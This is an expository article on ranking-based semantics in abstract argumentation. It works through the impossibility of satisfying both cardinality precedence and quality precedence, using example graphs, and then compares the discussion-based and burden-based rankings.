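# Cardinality precedence and quality precedence in ranking-based argumentation semantics

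## Argument graphs, attacks and rankings

Ranking-based semantics are rules that order the arguments in a debate from most to least acceptable, using only the record of which argument attacks which. They belong to formal argumentation, a part of artificial intelligence and logic that studies how to reach a verdict when arguments conflict. *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2013) introduced them and proved that none can satisfy both cardinality precedence (an argument with fewer attackers always ranks higher) and quality precedence (an argument whose strongest attacker is weaker always ranks higher). A designer must therefore decide whether many weak objections outweigh one strong one. The proof is short, but it requires some vocabulary and is interesting only after one has decided what an attack does to its target.

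### Arguments and attacks

An argument graph is a finite set of arguments and an attack relation between them. It is usually drawn with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. Most papers call it an argumentation framework and write it as a pair ⟨A, R⟩, where A is the set of arguments and aRb means that a attacks b.

Beuselinck (2023), in *Contribution to formal foundations of argumentation and case-based reasoning*, gives the example of a parent who tells a child that the child's grades are too low, because games are a distraction and a waste of time. The child replies that the grades have gone up this semester and that work goes better after playing. The parent answers that the grades are not going up fast enough. If x is the parent's last remark, y the child's reply and z the parent's opening complaint, then x attacks y and y attacks z, so the exchange is a chain of three points and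 two arrows.

The attackers of an argument are the arguments with an arrow to it. Its defenders are the arguments that attack one of its attackers. In the chain, y is the only attacker of z, and x is its only defender; x has neither. An argument that attacks its own attacker counts as its own defender. Some authors use "attacker" for an argument any odd number of steps away and "defender" for any even number, and add "direct" when they mean the narrow sense. Counting attackers relies on the narrow sense.

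The graph leaves out much of the family quarrel at the kitchen table. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, treated an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends solely on its relations to other arguments. This abstraction let Dung apply the same definitions to logic programs, the solutions of n-person games and the stable marriage problem. But Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin warn in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* that evaluating a graph is only the second of three steps. Someone must first build the graph from real material, and someone must later draw conclusions from the evaluation. In the family quarrel, a person decided that "not fast enough" attacks the child's reply, and the graph records the attack without the reasons for it.

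### Dung's grounded semantics

A semantics is a rule for evaluating the arguments in any argument graph. Dung took his guiding idea from the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs best" and formalized it using the notion of acceptability. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S of arguments if S attacks all of the argument's attackers. The characteristic function F maps a set S to the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, meaning the smallest set that F returns unchanged, and the grounded semantics accepts exactly the arguments in it.

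For a finite graph, the computation is easy. It starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The steps for the chain are as follows.

1. F(∅) = {x}. Nothing attacks x, so x needs no defence. Both y and z have an attacker, and the empty set attacks nobody on their behalf.
2. F({x}) = {x, z}. The only attacker of z is y, and x attacks y. Nothing attacks x, so y remains without help.
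3. F({x, z}) = {x, z}. The set has stopped growing, and it is the grounded extension.

Baroni and colleagues describe the same procedure with labels. It labels every unattacked argument "in" and every argument those attack "out", sets all of these aside, and repeats on what remains. Any argument still unlabelled when no more labels can be assigned is undecided. Here x and z are in and y is out, so the parent wins. The parent's opening complaint, z, gets the same label as the closing remark, x, even though z was attacked and had to be defended while x was never attacked.

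Arguments that attack each other in a circle can end up undecided. In a standard example, one argument says that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another says that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so F(∅) is empty and the cautious reasoner accepts neither. An outside attack can resolve the conflict. Dung imagines two people whose countries are at war, arguing over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government does not recognise his, and the second makes the same complaint in return. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is a terrorist one, which attacks the second speaker's argument. Now F(∅) contains only this third argument, and applying F again adds the first speaker's original complaint.

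Dung also defined two less cautious rules, the preferred and stable semantics, which can give several alternative extensions for the same graph. He proved that the grounded, preferred and stable semantics agree on every finite graph without cycles, so the differences between them don't matter for the graph behind the 2013 impossibility proof, which has no cycles.

### From killing to weakening

Amgoud and Ben-Naim find four assumptions in Dung's approach and its refinements, and put four others in their place.

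| Older assumption | Graded replacement |
|---|---|
| **Killing.** If an attacker belongs to an extension, its target cannot belong to that extension. | **Weakening.** An attack always lowers the acceptability of its target, perhaps only by a tiny amount, and lowers it more when the attacker is more acceptable. It never removes the target altogether. |
| **Existence.** One successful attack has the same effect as any number of them. | **Counting.** The more attacks there are, the greater the loss. |
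| **Absoluteness.** "Accepted", "rejected" and "undecided" make sense for one argument taken alone. | **Relativity.** Degrees of acceptability make sense only in comparison with each other. |
| **Flatness.** All accepted arguments are equally acceptable. | **Graduality.** There can be arbitrarily many degrees of acceptability. |

A conversation between two doctors illustrates the case against assuming that an attack kills the argument it targets. One doctor argues that a patient should have surgery because he has cancer. The other cites statistics showing that surgery is unlikely to improve his condition. The second argument counts against the first, but the doctors may still operate because a small chance of improvement is better than none.

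The case against existence, the older view that one successful attack has the same effect as several, can be illustrated with a car sale. A seller argues that a car must be powerful because Peugeot made it. The buyer hears that Peugeot engines break down before 300,000 km and becomes less confident, then learns that the airbags are unreliable and that spare parts are very expensive. Each objection weakens the seller's argument further. Under existence, the second and third objections would have no effect once the first had succeeded.

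The case against flatness comes from the chain in which x attacks y and y attacks z. If x only weakens y, then y's attack on z should still have some effect. So z should rank below x, although the grounded semantics gives them the same status.

I think these examples show that killing is optional, at least in decision-making, which is all Amgoud and Ben-Naim need. They do not show that every attack merely weakens its target. If the second doctor had said instead that the laboratory mixed up the samples and the patient has no cancer, that would seem to defeat the argument for surgery completely. Amgoud and Ben-Naim could reply that they allow an argument to be weakened "to an extreme extent", but this does not fully answer the objection, because both conversations have the same graph, with two points and one arrow. A rule that uses only the graph has to treat the discouraging statistics and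 the mistaken diagnosis alike.

They offer no example against absoluteness, and the older view has some merit here, because a ranking of three unacceptable arguments still places at least one of them at the top. Beuselinck remarks that fine-grained comparison may move away from the essence of acceptability, which is to predict whether an argument can be accepted at all.

Dung's approach remains reasonable for reasoning from inconsistent information, where arguments are built from logical formulas, attacks are contradictions, and it is natural for a single contradiction to defeat an argument. Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex (2026), in *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks*, still make much the same distinction, recommending extensions for defeasible reasoning and finer evaluations for decisions. Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical and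 Axiomatic Comparison of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, add online debate platforms, where users may also vote on arguments, to the uses for finer evaluations. They note that these evaluations answer a different question from Dung's, since an ordering of arguments does not show which ones a person could accept together.

Weakening and counting can conflict. Under weakening, stronger attackers do more harm, and under counting, more attackers do more harm. Neither determines how much extra strength offsets a smaller number of attackers. If one argument has more attackers than another and those attackers are also stronger, it is worse off on both considerations. If its attackers are more numerous but weaker, the four graded considerations do not settle which argument is worse off.

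### Rankings and scores

Amgoud and Ben-Naim define a ranking on a set of arguments as a total and transitive relation ⪰, where a ⪰ b means that a is at least as acceptable as b. Total means that for any a and b, either a ⪰ b or b ⪰ a, and if both hold, the two are tied. Transitive means that if a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c, then a ⪰ c. When b ⪰ a fails, a is strictly more acceptable than b, written a ≻ b. On the chain, the graded considerations lead to x ≻ z ≻ y because x has no attacker, z has a weakened one, and y has one at full strength.

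A ranking-based semantics is a function that turns every argument graph into a ranking of its arguments. Because it must cover every graph, a sensible ordering of one debate is not enough to define a semantics. A rule that gives a sensible ranking on the chain may give an odd one on a larger graph.

Later papers often relax the first property. Bonzon and colleagues require only a preorder, a relation that is transitive and in which each argument is at least as acceptable as itself. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) also uses preorders. Under this definition two arguments may be incomparable, with neither at least as acceptable as the other. This changes how "strictly more acceptable" must be defined. If b ⪰ a fails, a ⪰ b must hold in a total ranking but not necessarily in a partial one, so a ≻ b has to require both that a ⪰ b holds and that b ⪰ a fails. Amgoud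 and Ben-Naim wrote their postulates for total rankings and state only the second condition. If that wording were applied unchanged to partial rankings, a designer could satisfy two postulates that would otherwise conflict by leaving the arguments incomparable.

A gradual semantics gives each argument a value on an ordered scale, often a number between 0 and 1. Arguments are then ranked by value, with a ⪰ b whenever the value of a is at least that of b. If the values are numbers, the ranking is total. One of the earliest examples, Besnard and Hunter's h-categoriser, computes an argument's value by dividing 1 by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' values. On the chain, x gets 1, y gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and z gets 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, which again yields x ≻ z ≻ y.

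The ranking discards the distances between the scores. This loss is perhaps smaller than it looks, since Bonzon and colleagues observe that most such scores only make sense when compared with each other. Some rules rank arguments by comparing whole sequences of numbers rather than a single score per argument. Some numerical methods allow several solutions for the same graph, and so several rankings. Bonzon and colleagues left two of these methods out of their comparison because a ranking-based semantics has to return one ranking per graph.

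### Postulates, and why only the arrows count

A postulate is a condition on a semantics as a whole. Typically, it requires that, for every graph and every two arguments a and b in it, a ranks above b whenever they stand in a certain relation. A single graph can show that a semantics violates a postulate, but showing that the semantics satisfies it requires a proof that covers all graphs. Researchers use postulates to compare semantics by their general behaviour, and sometimes to show that no semantics can have two attractive properties together.

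The word has a weaker meaning here than in geometry. Amgoud and Ben-Naim use it for "any reasonable principle, be it very general or very specific", and each principle has to be justified by argument. They regard one of their own nine as mandatory and another as not at all mandatory.

Abstraction, the first of the nine properties, requires a ranking to depend only on the pattern of attacks. An isomorphism between two graphs is a one-to-one matching of their arguments that preserves every attack and every absence of attack. If two graphs are isomorphic, abstraction requires matched arguments to be ranked in the same order. For example, if one graph contains only a attacking b, and another contains only c attacking d, then a must rank relative to b exactly as c ranks relative to d, whatever the four arguments are about.

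Abstraction is strong enough to force a tie between the two arguments about Nixon, which attack each other, in any total ranking. Historical knowledge about Quakers or Republicans can't change this. Swapping the arguments leaves the graph unchanged, so "pacifist ⪰ not pacifist" is true exactly when "not pacifist ⪰ pacifist" is true. A total ranking must contain at least one of these relations, so it contains both.

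Amgoud and Ben-Naim justify abstraction only for cases where the data consist solely of nodes and arrows, because the rule then has no other information to use. Other authors add weights to the arguments, which may represent the certainty of the premises, the reliability of a source or the number of votes received, and a rule for weighted graphs can use them. Without weights, an attacker's "quality" can only mean its place in the ranking, rather than its eloquence or factual merit, and that place depends in turn on the attacker's own attackers.

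## The two postulates and the proof that they conflict

Weakening and counting leave open whether two weakened attackers do more harm than one attacker at full strength. Amgoud and Ben-Naim wrote two postulates with opposite answers. They regard both answers as reasonable in decision-making, but a designer can adopt at most one.

### Cardinality precedence and quality precedence

Let Att(a) be the set of attackers of a, and |Att(a)| the number of them. Both postulates apply to all arguments a and b in any argument graph.

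- **Cardinality precedence (CP).** If |Att(a)| < |Att(b)|, then a ≻ b.
- **Quality precedence (QP).** If Att(b) contains some c such that c ≻ d for every d in Att(a), then a ≻ b.

CP ranks the argument with fewer attackers strictly higher, whatever those attackers are like. QP ranks a strictly above b when b has an attacker that outranks every attacker of a, however many attackers a has. In a total ranking, any non-empty finite set of arguments has at least one highest-ranked member. So when a and b both have attackers, QP ranks a strictly above b if b's strongest attacker outranks a's strongest attacker.

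CP gives absolute precedence to the number of attackers, and QP to their strength. Under either postulate, no advantage on the other criterion can make up for a disadvantage on the one that takes precedence. If one argument has 100 unattacked attackers and another has 101 attackers that are all attacked themselves, CP still ranks the first argument higher. If one argument has a thousand attackers and another has a single attacker that ranks just above all thousand, QP ranks the argument with a thousand attackers higher.

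CP is easier to check than QP because its condition involves only the number of arrows. QP's condition contains ≻, which is part of the ranking that the postulate constrains. To apply QP to a and b, one must know how their attackers rank, which usually depends on the attackers' own attackers. In a graph without cycles, one can start from the unattacked arguments and work along the arrows.

A cycle may have no such starting point. The two arguments about Nixon attack each other. If a ranking puts the pacifist argument strictly on top, the other argument has the higher-ranking attacker, so QP requires the pacifist argument to be on top, which it already is. The opposite ranking satisfies QP for the same reason. A tie also satisfies QP, because its condition then fails in both directions. QP therefore allows all three rankings of this graph, and abstraction is needed to force the tie.

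Both postulates also leave many pairs unranked. CP does not order arguments with equally many attackers, and QP does not order arguments whose strongest attackers tie. Sometimes one postulate orders a pair that the other does not. Suppose x attacks y and y attacks z. CP ranks x above y and z but does not order y and z, since each has one attacker. QP ranks z above y because y's attacker, x, ranks above z's attacker, y. Together the postulates give x ≻ z ≻ y, the same order as the h-categoriser.

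### The proof on seven arguments

The two postulates conflict when one of two arguments has fewer attackers but the other has only weaker ones. Amgoud and Ben-Naim illustrate this with a graph of seven arguments and five attacks.

| Argument | Its attackers | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| h, g, e | none | 0 |
| c | h | 1 |
| d | g | 1 |
| b | e | 1 |
| a | c and d | 2 |

So a has two attackers, each attacked by an unattacked argument, while b has one attacker, which is unattacked. Suppose that some ranking of this graph satisfies both CP and QP.

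1. Compare e with c. Since |Att(e)| = 0 and |Att(c)| = 1, CP gives e ≻ c.
2. Compare e with d. Since |Att(d)| = 1, CP gives e ≻ d in the same way.
3. The only attackers of a are c and d, and e attacks b. By steps 1 and 2, b has an attacker that ranks strictly above every attacker of a. This is QP's condition, so QP gives a ≻ b.
4. Compare a with b directly. Since |Att(b)| = 1 and |Att(a)| = 2, CP gives b ≻ a.
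5. Steps 3 and 4 put a strictly above b and b strictly above a, which is impossible.

A ranking-based semantics must return a ranking for every graph, including this one, so no ranking-based semantics satisfies both postulates. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call the result unsurprising and support it only by pointing out that the postulates require opposite rankings on this graph. The proof needs no third postulate, because CP already implies the principle used in the first two steps, that unattacked arguments rank above attacked ones.

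Dung's grounded semantics accepts h, g and e first, then a, which h and g defend, and it rejects b. Amgoud and Ben-Naim remark that a should naturally rank above b if a single unattacked attacker can kill its target. The dilemma arises only if one thinks that c and d still harm a somewhat after h and g have attacked them.

### A four-argument version

The seven-argument graph consists of two separate debates, one containing a and the other containing b, with no arrows between them. A critic could say that the conflict comes from comparing arguments across unrelated debates, and that a sensible ranking would leave such arguments incomparable.

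A smaller graph answers this objection. Let h attack both c and d, and let c and d both attack a. All four arguments now belong to one debate, and the postulates conflict over how to rank a against c, one of its own attackers.

CP ranks h above c and d, because h has no attackers and they have one each. Since h attacks c, and the attackers of a are c and d, QP gives a ≻ c. But c has one attacker and a has two, so CP gives c ≻ a. The same proof works with d in place of c, since c and d have symmetric positions in the graph.

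Three arguments are enough to produce the conflict if an argument may attack itself, as the definition of an argument graph allows. Let h attack c, and let c and a both attack a. CP gives h ≻ c ≻ a. Since h then outranks both attackers of a, QP gives a ≻ c. This version is less persuasive than the one with four arguments, because some people hold that a self-attacking argument is defective and should always rank last. They could reject a ≻ c for that reason, which has nothing to do with the number or strength of the attackers.

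### Void precedence follows from either postulate

Void precedence (VP) requires an unattacked argument to rank strictly above every attacked one. Amgoud and Ben-Naim list it as a separate postulate, but it follows from either cardinality precedence (CP) or quality precedence (QP) alone.

*Subsumption and Incompatibility between Principles in Ranking-based Argumentation* (Besnard, David and colleagues, 2017) gives the derivation from CP. If a has no attackers and b has at least one, then |Att(a)| = 0 < |Att(b)|, so a ≻ b by CP.

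For QP, again let a have no attackers, and let c be any attacker of b. QP's condition is that c ≻ d for every d in Att(a). Since Att(a) is empty, the condition holds vacuously, and QP gives a ≻ b.

*A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues, 2016) treats the grounded semantics as a ranking with two levels, accepted and rejected. Its table lists this semantics as satisfying QP but not VP, which is impossible under the paper's own formula for QP. In the chain, the grounded semantics accepts both x and z and so ties them, whereas QP requires the unattacked x to rank strictly above z. For the table entry to be correct, QP would at least have to exclude arguments without attackers. The impossibility theorem would still hold after that change, because the proof applies QP only to a, which has two attackers, and gets e ≻ c and e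 ≻ d from CP.

With QP as written, each postulate reaches its verdict on the seven-argument graph without help from the other. QP implies VP, VP puts e above c and d, and a ≻ b follows. The same reasoning puts a above c and d, whose attackers h and g are also unattacked. The two postulates taken separately therefore yield these orders, with no verdict inside a group:

| Postulate | Top | Middle | Bottom |
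|---|---|---|---|
| CP | h, g, e | b, c, d | a |
| QP | h, g, e | a | b, c, d |

Since QP implies VP, weakening CP does little to avoid the conflict. Suppose a weaker CP applies only when one argument has at least ten more attackers than the other. If a has eleven attackers instead of two, each with its own unattacked attacker, and b still has only the unattacked attacker e, the weaker CP ranks b above a. By VP, e ranks above all eleven attackers of a, so QP ranks a above b. The same conflict arises for any larger threshold if a has enough attackers. QP is therefore incompatible with any view on which enough weakened attackers outweigh one unattacked attacker, including CP, which requires only one extra attacker.

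### What the contradiction rests on

The last step of the proof assumes that a ≻ b and b ≻ a cannot both hold. Whether this is true depends on how ≻ is defined.

Under the 2013 definition, QP implies only that b ⪰ a fails in the seven-argument graph, and CP implies only that a ⪰ b fails. Both can hold if a and b are incomparable. But Amgoud and Ben-Naim define rankings as total, which rules out incomparable arguments, so their theorem is correct as they state it.

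Without totality, a relation could satisfy both postulates by leaving arguments incomparable. In the most extreme case, every argument is at least as acceptable as itself and no two different arguments are comparable. This relation is transitive, but it gives no information about the debate. Under the 2013 wording it satisfies CP and QP on every graph, because both postulates require only that some comparison fail, and here every comparison between different arguments fails.

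Bonzon and colleagues closed this loophole in 2016. They treat totality as a separate property, which they think every ranking-based semantics should have, and they define a ≻ b to require both that a ⪰ b holds and that b ⪰ a fails. Strict preference is therefore asymmetric by definition. On the seven-argument graph, CP requires b ⪰ a to hold and QP requires it to fail, so no relation, total or partial, can satisfy both. A semantics that leaves a and b incomparable, which previously satisfied both postulates, now violates both.

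The theorem also assumes that a semantics must handle every graph. Besnard and colleagues argue that a single pathological graph should not be enough to call two principles incompatible. They distinguish weak incompatibility, which requires only one graph with conflicting verdicts, from strong incompatibility. Two principles are strongly incompatible if, whenever one applies to a pair of arguments, the other applies to the same pair in reverse. They also point out that any principle about quantity is weakly incompatible with any principle about quality, even though the two can agree on some graphs.

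By this standard, CP and QP are only weakly incompatible. In the chain, both put x above y, and QP also puts z above y, a pair that CP does not rank. But the seven-argument graph is hardly pathological, since it compares an argument facing two answered objections with an argument facing one unanswered objection, which must happen in almost any long discussion. A semantics could avoid the conflict by excluding such graphs, but it would then not cover the cases for which people want a ranking.

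A later paper, *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* by Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, restates CP and QP for gradual semantics on graphs whose arguments have basic strengths between 0 and 1. It calls an argument with a final strength of 0 "lifeless", and its CP counts only attackers that are alive. *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, by Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, uses nearly the same wording but adds to QP the condition that the stronger attacker must be alive. Both papers describe CP and QP as incompatible.

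When CP ignores lifeless attackers, this no longer always holds. Suppose all arguments start with strength 1, and a rule gives 1 to every argument in the grounded extension and 0 to the rest. On the seven-argument graph, h, g, e and a get 1, while b, c and d get 0. Since a has no living attackers and b has one, the new CP ranks a above b, as QP does.

The agreement extends to all graphs of this kind. As Doder and colleagues word them, each postulate applies only if the argument that should rank higher has positive strength, which here means that it belongs to the grounded extension and scores 1. The conditions also guarantee that the other argument has a living attacker, which is therefore in the grounded extension. This keeps the other argument out of the extension, so it scores 0 and both postulates hold.

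The missing assumption is what Amgoud and colleagues call resilience, which they treat as optional. It means that no attack reduces an argument to 0 if the argument started with positive strength. With resilience, every attacker in the test graph is alive and the original proof holds. The 2013 theorem does not need resilience because its version of CP counts all attackers, dead or alive. But the refined version fits the motivation better. Someone who believes that attacks kill arguments has no reason to count c and d against a, so the choice between number and strength is a problem only for those who believe that attacks weaken arguments.

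### The red car and the blue car

To support their claim that both options are reasonable, Amgoud and Ben-Naim tell a story about choosing between two cars. The story has the same structure as the seven-argument graph.

| Argument | Content | Target |
|---|---|---|
| a | The blue car got five stars out of five in our favourite car magazine. | none |
| c | The magazine ignores a 0.5 probability that the blue car's engine fails before 300,000 km, with repairs costing 2,000 euros. | a |
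| h | A friend who is a mechanic would take 10% off engine repairs. | c |
| d | The magazine ignores a 0.5 probability that someone steals the blue car within ten years. Insurance would replace it, less 2,000 euros. | a |
| g | Vehicle theft in our neighbourhood is 10% below average. | d |
| b | The red car got five stars out of five in the same magazine. | none |
| e | The magazine ignores that the red car costs 1,000 euros more. | b |

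Here they find it intuitive that b is more acceptable than a, because the two objections to the blue car, though slightly weakened by h and g, are together stronger than the one objection to the red car. Then they change only the price difference. If the red car costs 4,000 euros more, they find it intuitive that a is more acceptable than b.

They appeal to intuition rather than calculation, but a rough estimate of expected costs supports them. With the discount, the engine trouble costs 0.5 × 1,800 = 900 euros on average. If the lower theft rate reduces the probability of theft from 0.5 to 0.45, theft also costs 0.45 × 2,000 = 900 euros on average. Together, these objections to the blue car amount to an expected cost of 1,800 euros. A price gap of 1,000 euros is smaller than that and a gap of 4,000 euros is larger, so the verdict should change at a gap of around 1,800 euros.

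The arrows are the same at both prices, so any rule that satisfies abstraction, and therefore uses only the arrows, must rank a and b the same way both times. Ranking b higher is wrong at 4,000 euros, ranking a higher is wrong at 1,000 euros, and a tie is wrong at both prices. This is true whether the rule satisfies CP, QP or neither. The correct ranking depends on the size of each objection, which is not in the graph. The graph alone is therefore not enough to determine whether CP or QP is the better postulate, and a designer who picks one is choosing a default for use when the sizes are unknown.

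The obvious remedy is to supply the missing information by using the weighted graphs of Amgoud and colleagues, in which e could have a greater basic strength at 4,000 euros than at 1,000. Both cars have five stars, so a and b would have equal basic strength, as the weighted versions of CP and QP require.

This does not help either postulate. CP ranks the red car's rating, b, higher at any price gap, because b has one living attacker and the blue car's rating, a, has two. If strengths follow the expected costs, QP ranks a higher at both prices, because even 1,000 euros is more than the 900 of either objection alone. A rule that reproduces both of the authors' verdicts therefore has to violate QP at 1,000 euros and CP at 4,000. The example shows that either order of a and b can be right, so it seems a weak defence of always giving precedence to number or always giving it to strength.

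A defender of the postulates could reply that the answer is fixed for some subjects. For CP, Amgoud and colleagues give the example of a debate over the best YouTuber, where an argument against a candidate is that some viewer follows a rival. A celebrity's choice may count for more, but counting viewers is a good first strategy because large followings matter on social networks. For QP, they suggest a Fields medallist (a winner of one of mathematics' highest honours) who asserts something that three students deny. We would probably believe the medallist.

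Both examples are plausible, but the reason for the choice comes from knowledge of the subject. The medallist example also doesn't closely match the 2013 postulate, because the medallist's authority comes from expertise, which a weighted graph could record as basic strength. In an unweighted graph, a medallist whom nobody contradicts ranks no higher than an uncontradicted student.

### Satisfying neither postulate

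The theorem shows that no semantics can satisfy both CP and QP, but a semantics may satisfy either one alone or neither. In *Ranking Arguments With Compensation-Based Semantics*, Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2016) hold that no solution is ideal in general and that the choice depends on the application. They add a third possibility, in which several weak attacks on one argument exactly balance one strong attack on another. For example, in a decision with several criteria, three minor criteria may together matter as much as one major criterion, and then the two arguments should tie.

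Any total ranking of the seven-argument graph must either put b above a, which violates QP, put a above b, which violates CP, or tie them, which violates both because each postulate requires a strict preference. The h-categoriser ties them at 1/2. Argument e gets 1, so b gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, while c and d get 1/2 each, so a gets 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

The graph can therefore quickly show that a semantics lacks one of the postulates, but not that it has the other. A rule might rank a above b here because two weakened attackers are too few to push a below b, but rank b above a when there are eleven. Such a rule violates CP on the first graph and QP on the second, with no tie between a and b on either.

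Rankings of this third kind are common. *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) notes that the h-categoriser satisfies neither postulate. In the table by Bonzon and colleagues, four of the seven semantics also satisfy neither, or five if one corrects the entry for the grounded semantics. Doder and colleagues define compensation as the violation of both CP and QP. This definition is broad enough to cover both a rule that carefully weighs the number of attackers against their strength and a rule that ties all arguments in every graph.

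Some of these rankings could satisfy CP with a small change. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) presents a ranking that does not satisfy CP, and observes that a lexicographic refinement would. Such a refinement would first compare arguments by their number of attackers, preferring fewer, and use the next criterion only to break ties.

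## Rankings that count attackers first

After their impossibility proof, Amgoud and Ben-Naim presented two rankings that satisfy cardinality precedence (CP): the discussion-based semantics (Dbs) and the burden-based semantics (Bbs). Both give every argument a sequence of numbers and compare the sequences lexicographically, so the argument with the smaller number at the first place where two sequences differ ranks higher. Of the nine postulates from 2013, Bbs satisfies all except quality precedence (QP), and Dbs satisfies seven.

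### Discussion-based semantics

A linear discussion for an argument a is a sequence of arguments that starts with a, where each argument after the first attacks the one before it. Its length is the number of arguments in it. In the seven-argument test graph, h attacks c, g attacks d, c and d attack a, and e attacks b. The linear discussions for a are ⟨a⟩, ⟨a, c⟩, ⟨a, d⟩, ⟨a, c, h⟩ and ⟨a, d, g⟩.

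A discussion of odd length is won, because it ends with a itself or with an argument on a's side. A discussion of even length is lost, because it ends with an argument on the other side. If N is the number of linear discussions for a of length i, the discussion count is

- Disᵢ(a) = −N if i is odd,
- Disᵢ(a) = N if i is even.

Lost discussions thus add to the count and won discussions subtract from it. Dbs ranks a strictly above b if a has the smaller count at the first length where their counts differ. If the counts never differ, the two arguments tie. The test graph has these counts:

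| Length | h, g, e | b, c, d | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking puts h, g and e at the top, then b, c and d, then a. Although a has two defenders and b has none, a ranks below b because defenders are counted at length 3, and the comparison between a and b ended at length 2.

Discussion-based semantics satisfies CP in every graph. The only discussion of length 1 for an argument is the argument alone, so the first count is always −1. There is one discussion of length 2 for each attacker, so Dis₂(a) = |Att(a)|. If a has fewer attackers than b, their counts first differ at length 2 and a ranks higher, as CP requires. Bonzon and colleagues measure length in attacks instead of arguments, which drops the constant first entry and compares the number of attackers first.

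### Burden-based semantics

Bbs works in steps. Every argument starts with a burden number of 1, and each step recomputes all the numbers at once from those of the step before:

- Bur₀(a) = 1,
- Burᵢ(a) = 1 + the sum of 1/Burᵢ₋₁(x) over all attackers x of a.

An attacker with a large burden adds little to its target's burden, because the attacker's burden is in the denominator of the term it adds.

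| Step | h, g, e | b, c, d | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and above | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Bbs gives the same ranking as Dbs. At step 1, a has a burden of 1 + 1/1 + 1/1 = 3 and b has 1 + 1/1 = 2, so b ranks higher. At step 2, the attackers c and d have burdens of 2 each, and a falls to 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, the same as b. Comparing only these final burdens would tie a and b. The h-categoriser ties them because its scores are the reciprocals of the limits. Bbs compares the whole sequences from the first step, so the difference at step 1 ranks b above a.

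Since all burdens are 1 at step 0, Bur₁(a) is 1 + |Att(a)|. Step 1 therefore enforces CP, as length 2 does in Dbs. The attackers' own attackers first affect the ranking at step 2, and only between arguments with the same number of attackers.

Suppose two arguments have two attackers each. One of these four attackers is itself attacked by an unattacked argument, and the other three are unattacked. Under the burden-based semantics, both arguments get a burden of 3 at step 1. At step 2, the one with the weakened attacker gets 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5 and the other stays at 3, so the defended argument ranks higher. Dbs gives the same ranking, because at length 3 the defended argument has a count of −1 and the other has 0.

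Bbs ranks arguments by their sequences without giving each one a single score, so *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* uses it as an example of a ranking without numerical strengths.

### Distributed defence

Bonzon and colleagues observe that the two rankings often agree. Amgoud and Ben-Naim give a graph where the rankings differ. In this graph, c and d attack a, and i and j attack b.

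- On a's side, h attacks c, g attacks d, and l attacks h.
- On b's side, e and k both attack j, and nothing attacks i.

Each of a and b has two attackers and two defenders, so everything depends on how the rankings break the tie.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Dbs, length 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dbs, length 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dbs, length 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Dbs, length 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Bbs, step 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bbs, step 1 | 3 | 3 |
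| Bbs, step 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Bbs, step 3 | 2.17 | 2.33 |

Dbs finds no difference until length 4, where a has a lost discussion, ⟨a, c, h, l⟩, and b has none, so it ranks b above a. Bbs finds a difference at step 2. Both of a's attackers have a burden of 2, so a gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. Of b's attackers, j has a burden of 3 and i a burden of 1, so b gets 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 7/3. Bbs ranks a above b because a's burden is lower. The attack from l on h raises a's burden at step 3, but by then the order is fixed.

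The difference comes from distributed-defence precedence, a postulate that Bbs satisfies and Dbs violates. A defence is simple if every defender attacks exactly one of the attackers, and distributed if each attacker has at most one attacker of its own. If a and b have equally many attackers and equally many defenders, both defences are simple, and only a's is distributed, the postulate requires a to rank strictly above b. In the example, a's two defenders attack one attacker each, while b's two defenders both attack j and neither attacks i. Amgoud and Ben-Naim describe a distributed defence as one without "overkill", but they call the postulate not at all mandatory.

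Bbs satisfies the postulate because it uses reciprocals. At step 2, an attacker with no attackers adds 1 to its target's burden. With one attacker of its own it adds 1/2, with two it adds 1/3, and with three it adds 1/4. The first defender against an attacker therefore removes 1/2 from the burden, the second only 1/6, and the third 1/12. A fixed number of defenders removes the most burden if each attacks a different attacker. Dbs subtracts one for each won discussion of length 3, however the defenders are distributed. If l is deleted from the example, Dbs ties a and b, which already violates the postulate. With l present, Dbs reverses their order.

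Bbs seems to give the better answer on this graph, since both of a's attackers, c and d, are themselves attacked, while i, which attacks b, is not. QP would also rank a above b, because the unattacked i outranks both c and d. Dbs can therefore depart from QP even when the numbers of attackers are equal and CP does not apply, because it breaks the tie with another count.

Bbs comes closer to measuring the attackers' quality, but it adds up their effects instead of comparing the strongest attackers. Suppose a and b each have three attackers. Each of a's attackers has one unattacked attacker of its own. One of b's attackers is unattacked, and the other two have 100 unattacked attackers each. At step 2, a gets 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 and b gets 1 + 1 + 2/101, or about 2.02. Bbs ranks b higher because its value is lower, although QP would rank b lower because its unattacked attacker is stronger than any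 of a's attackers. Applying CP first and QP second would therefore give a different ranking from either Dbs or Bbs.

### A hundred replies to each objection

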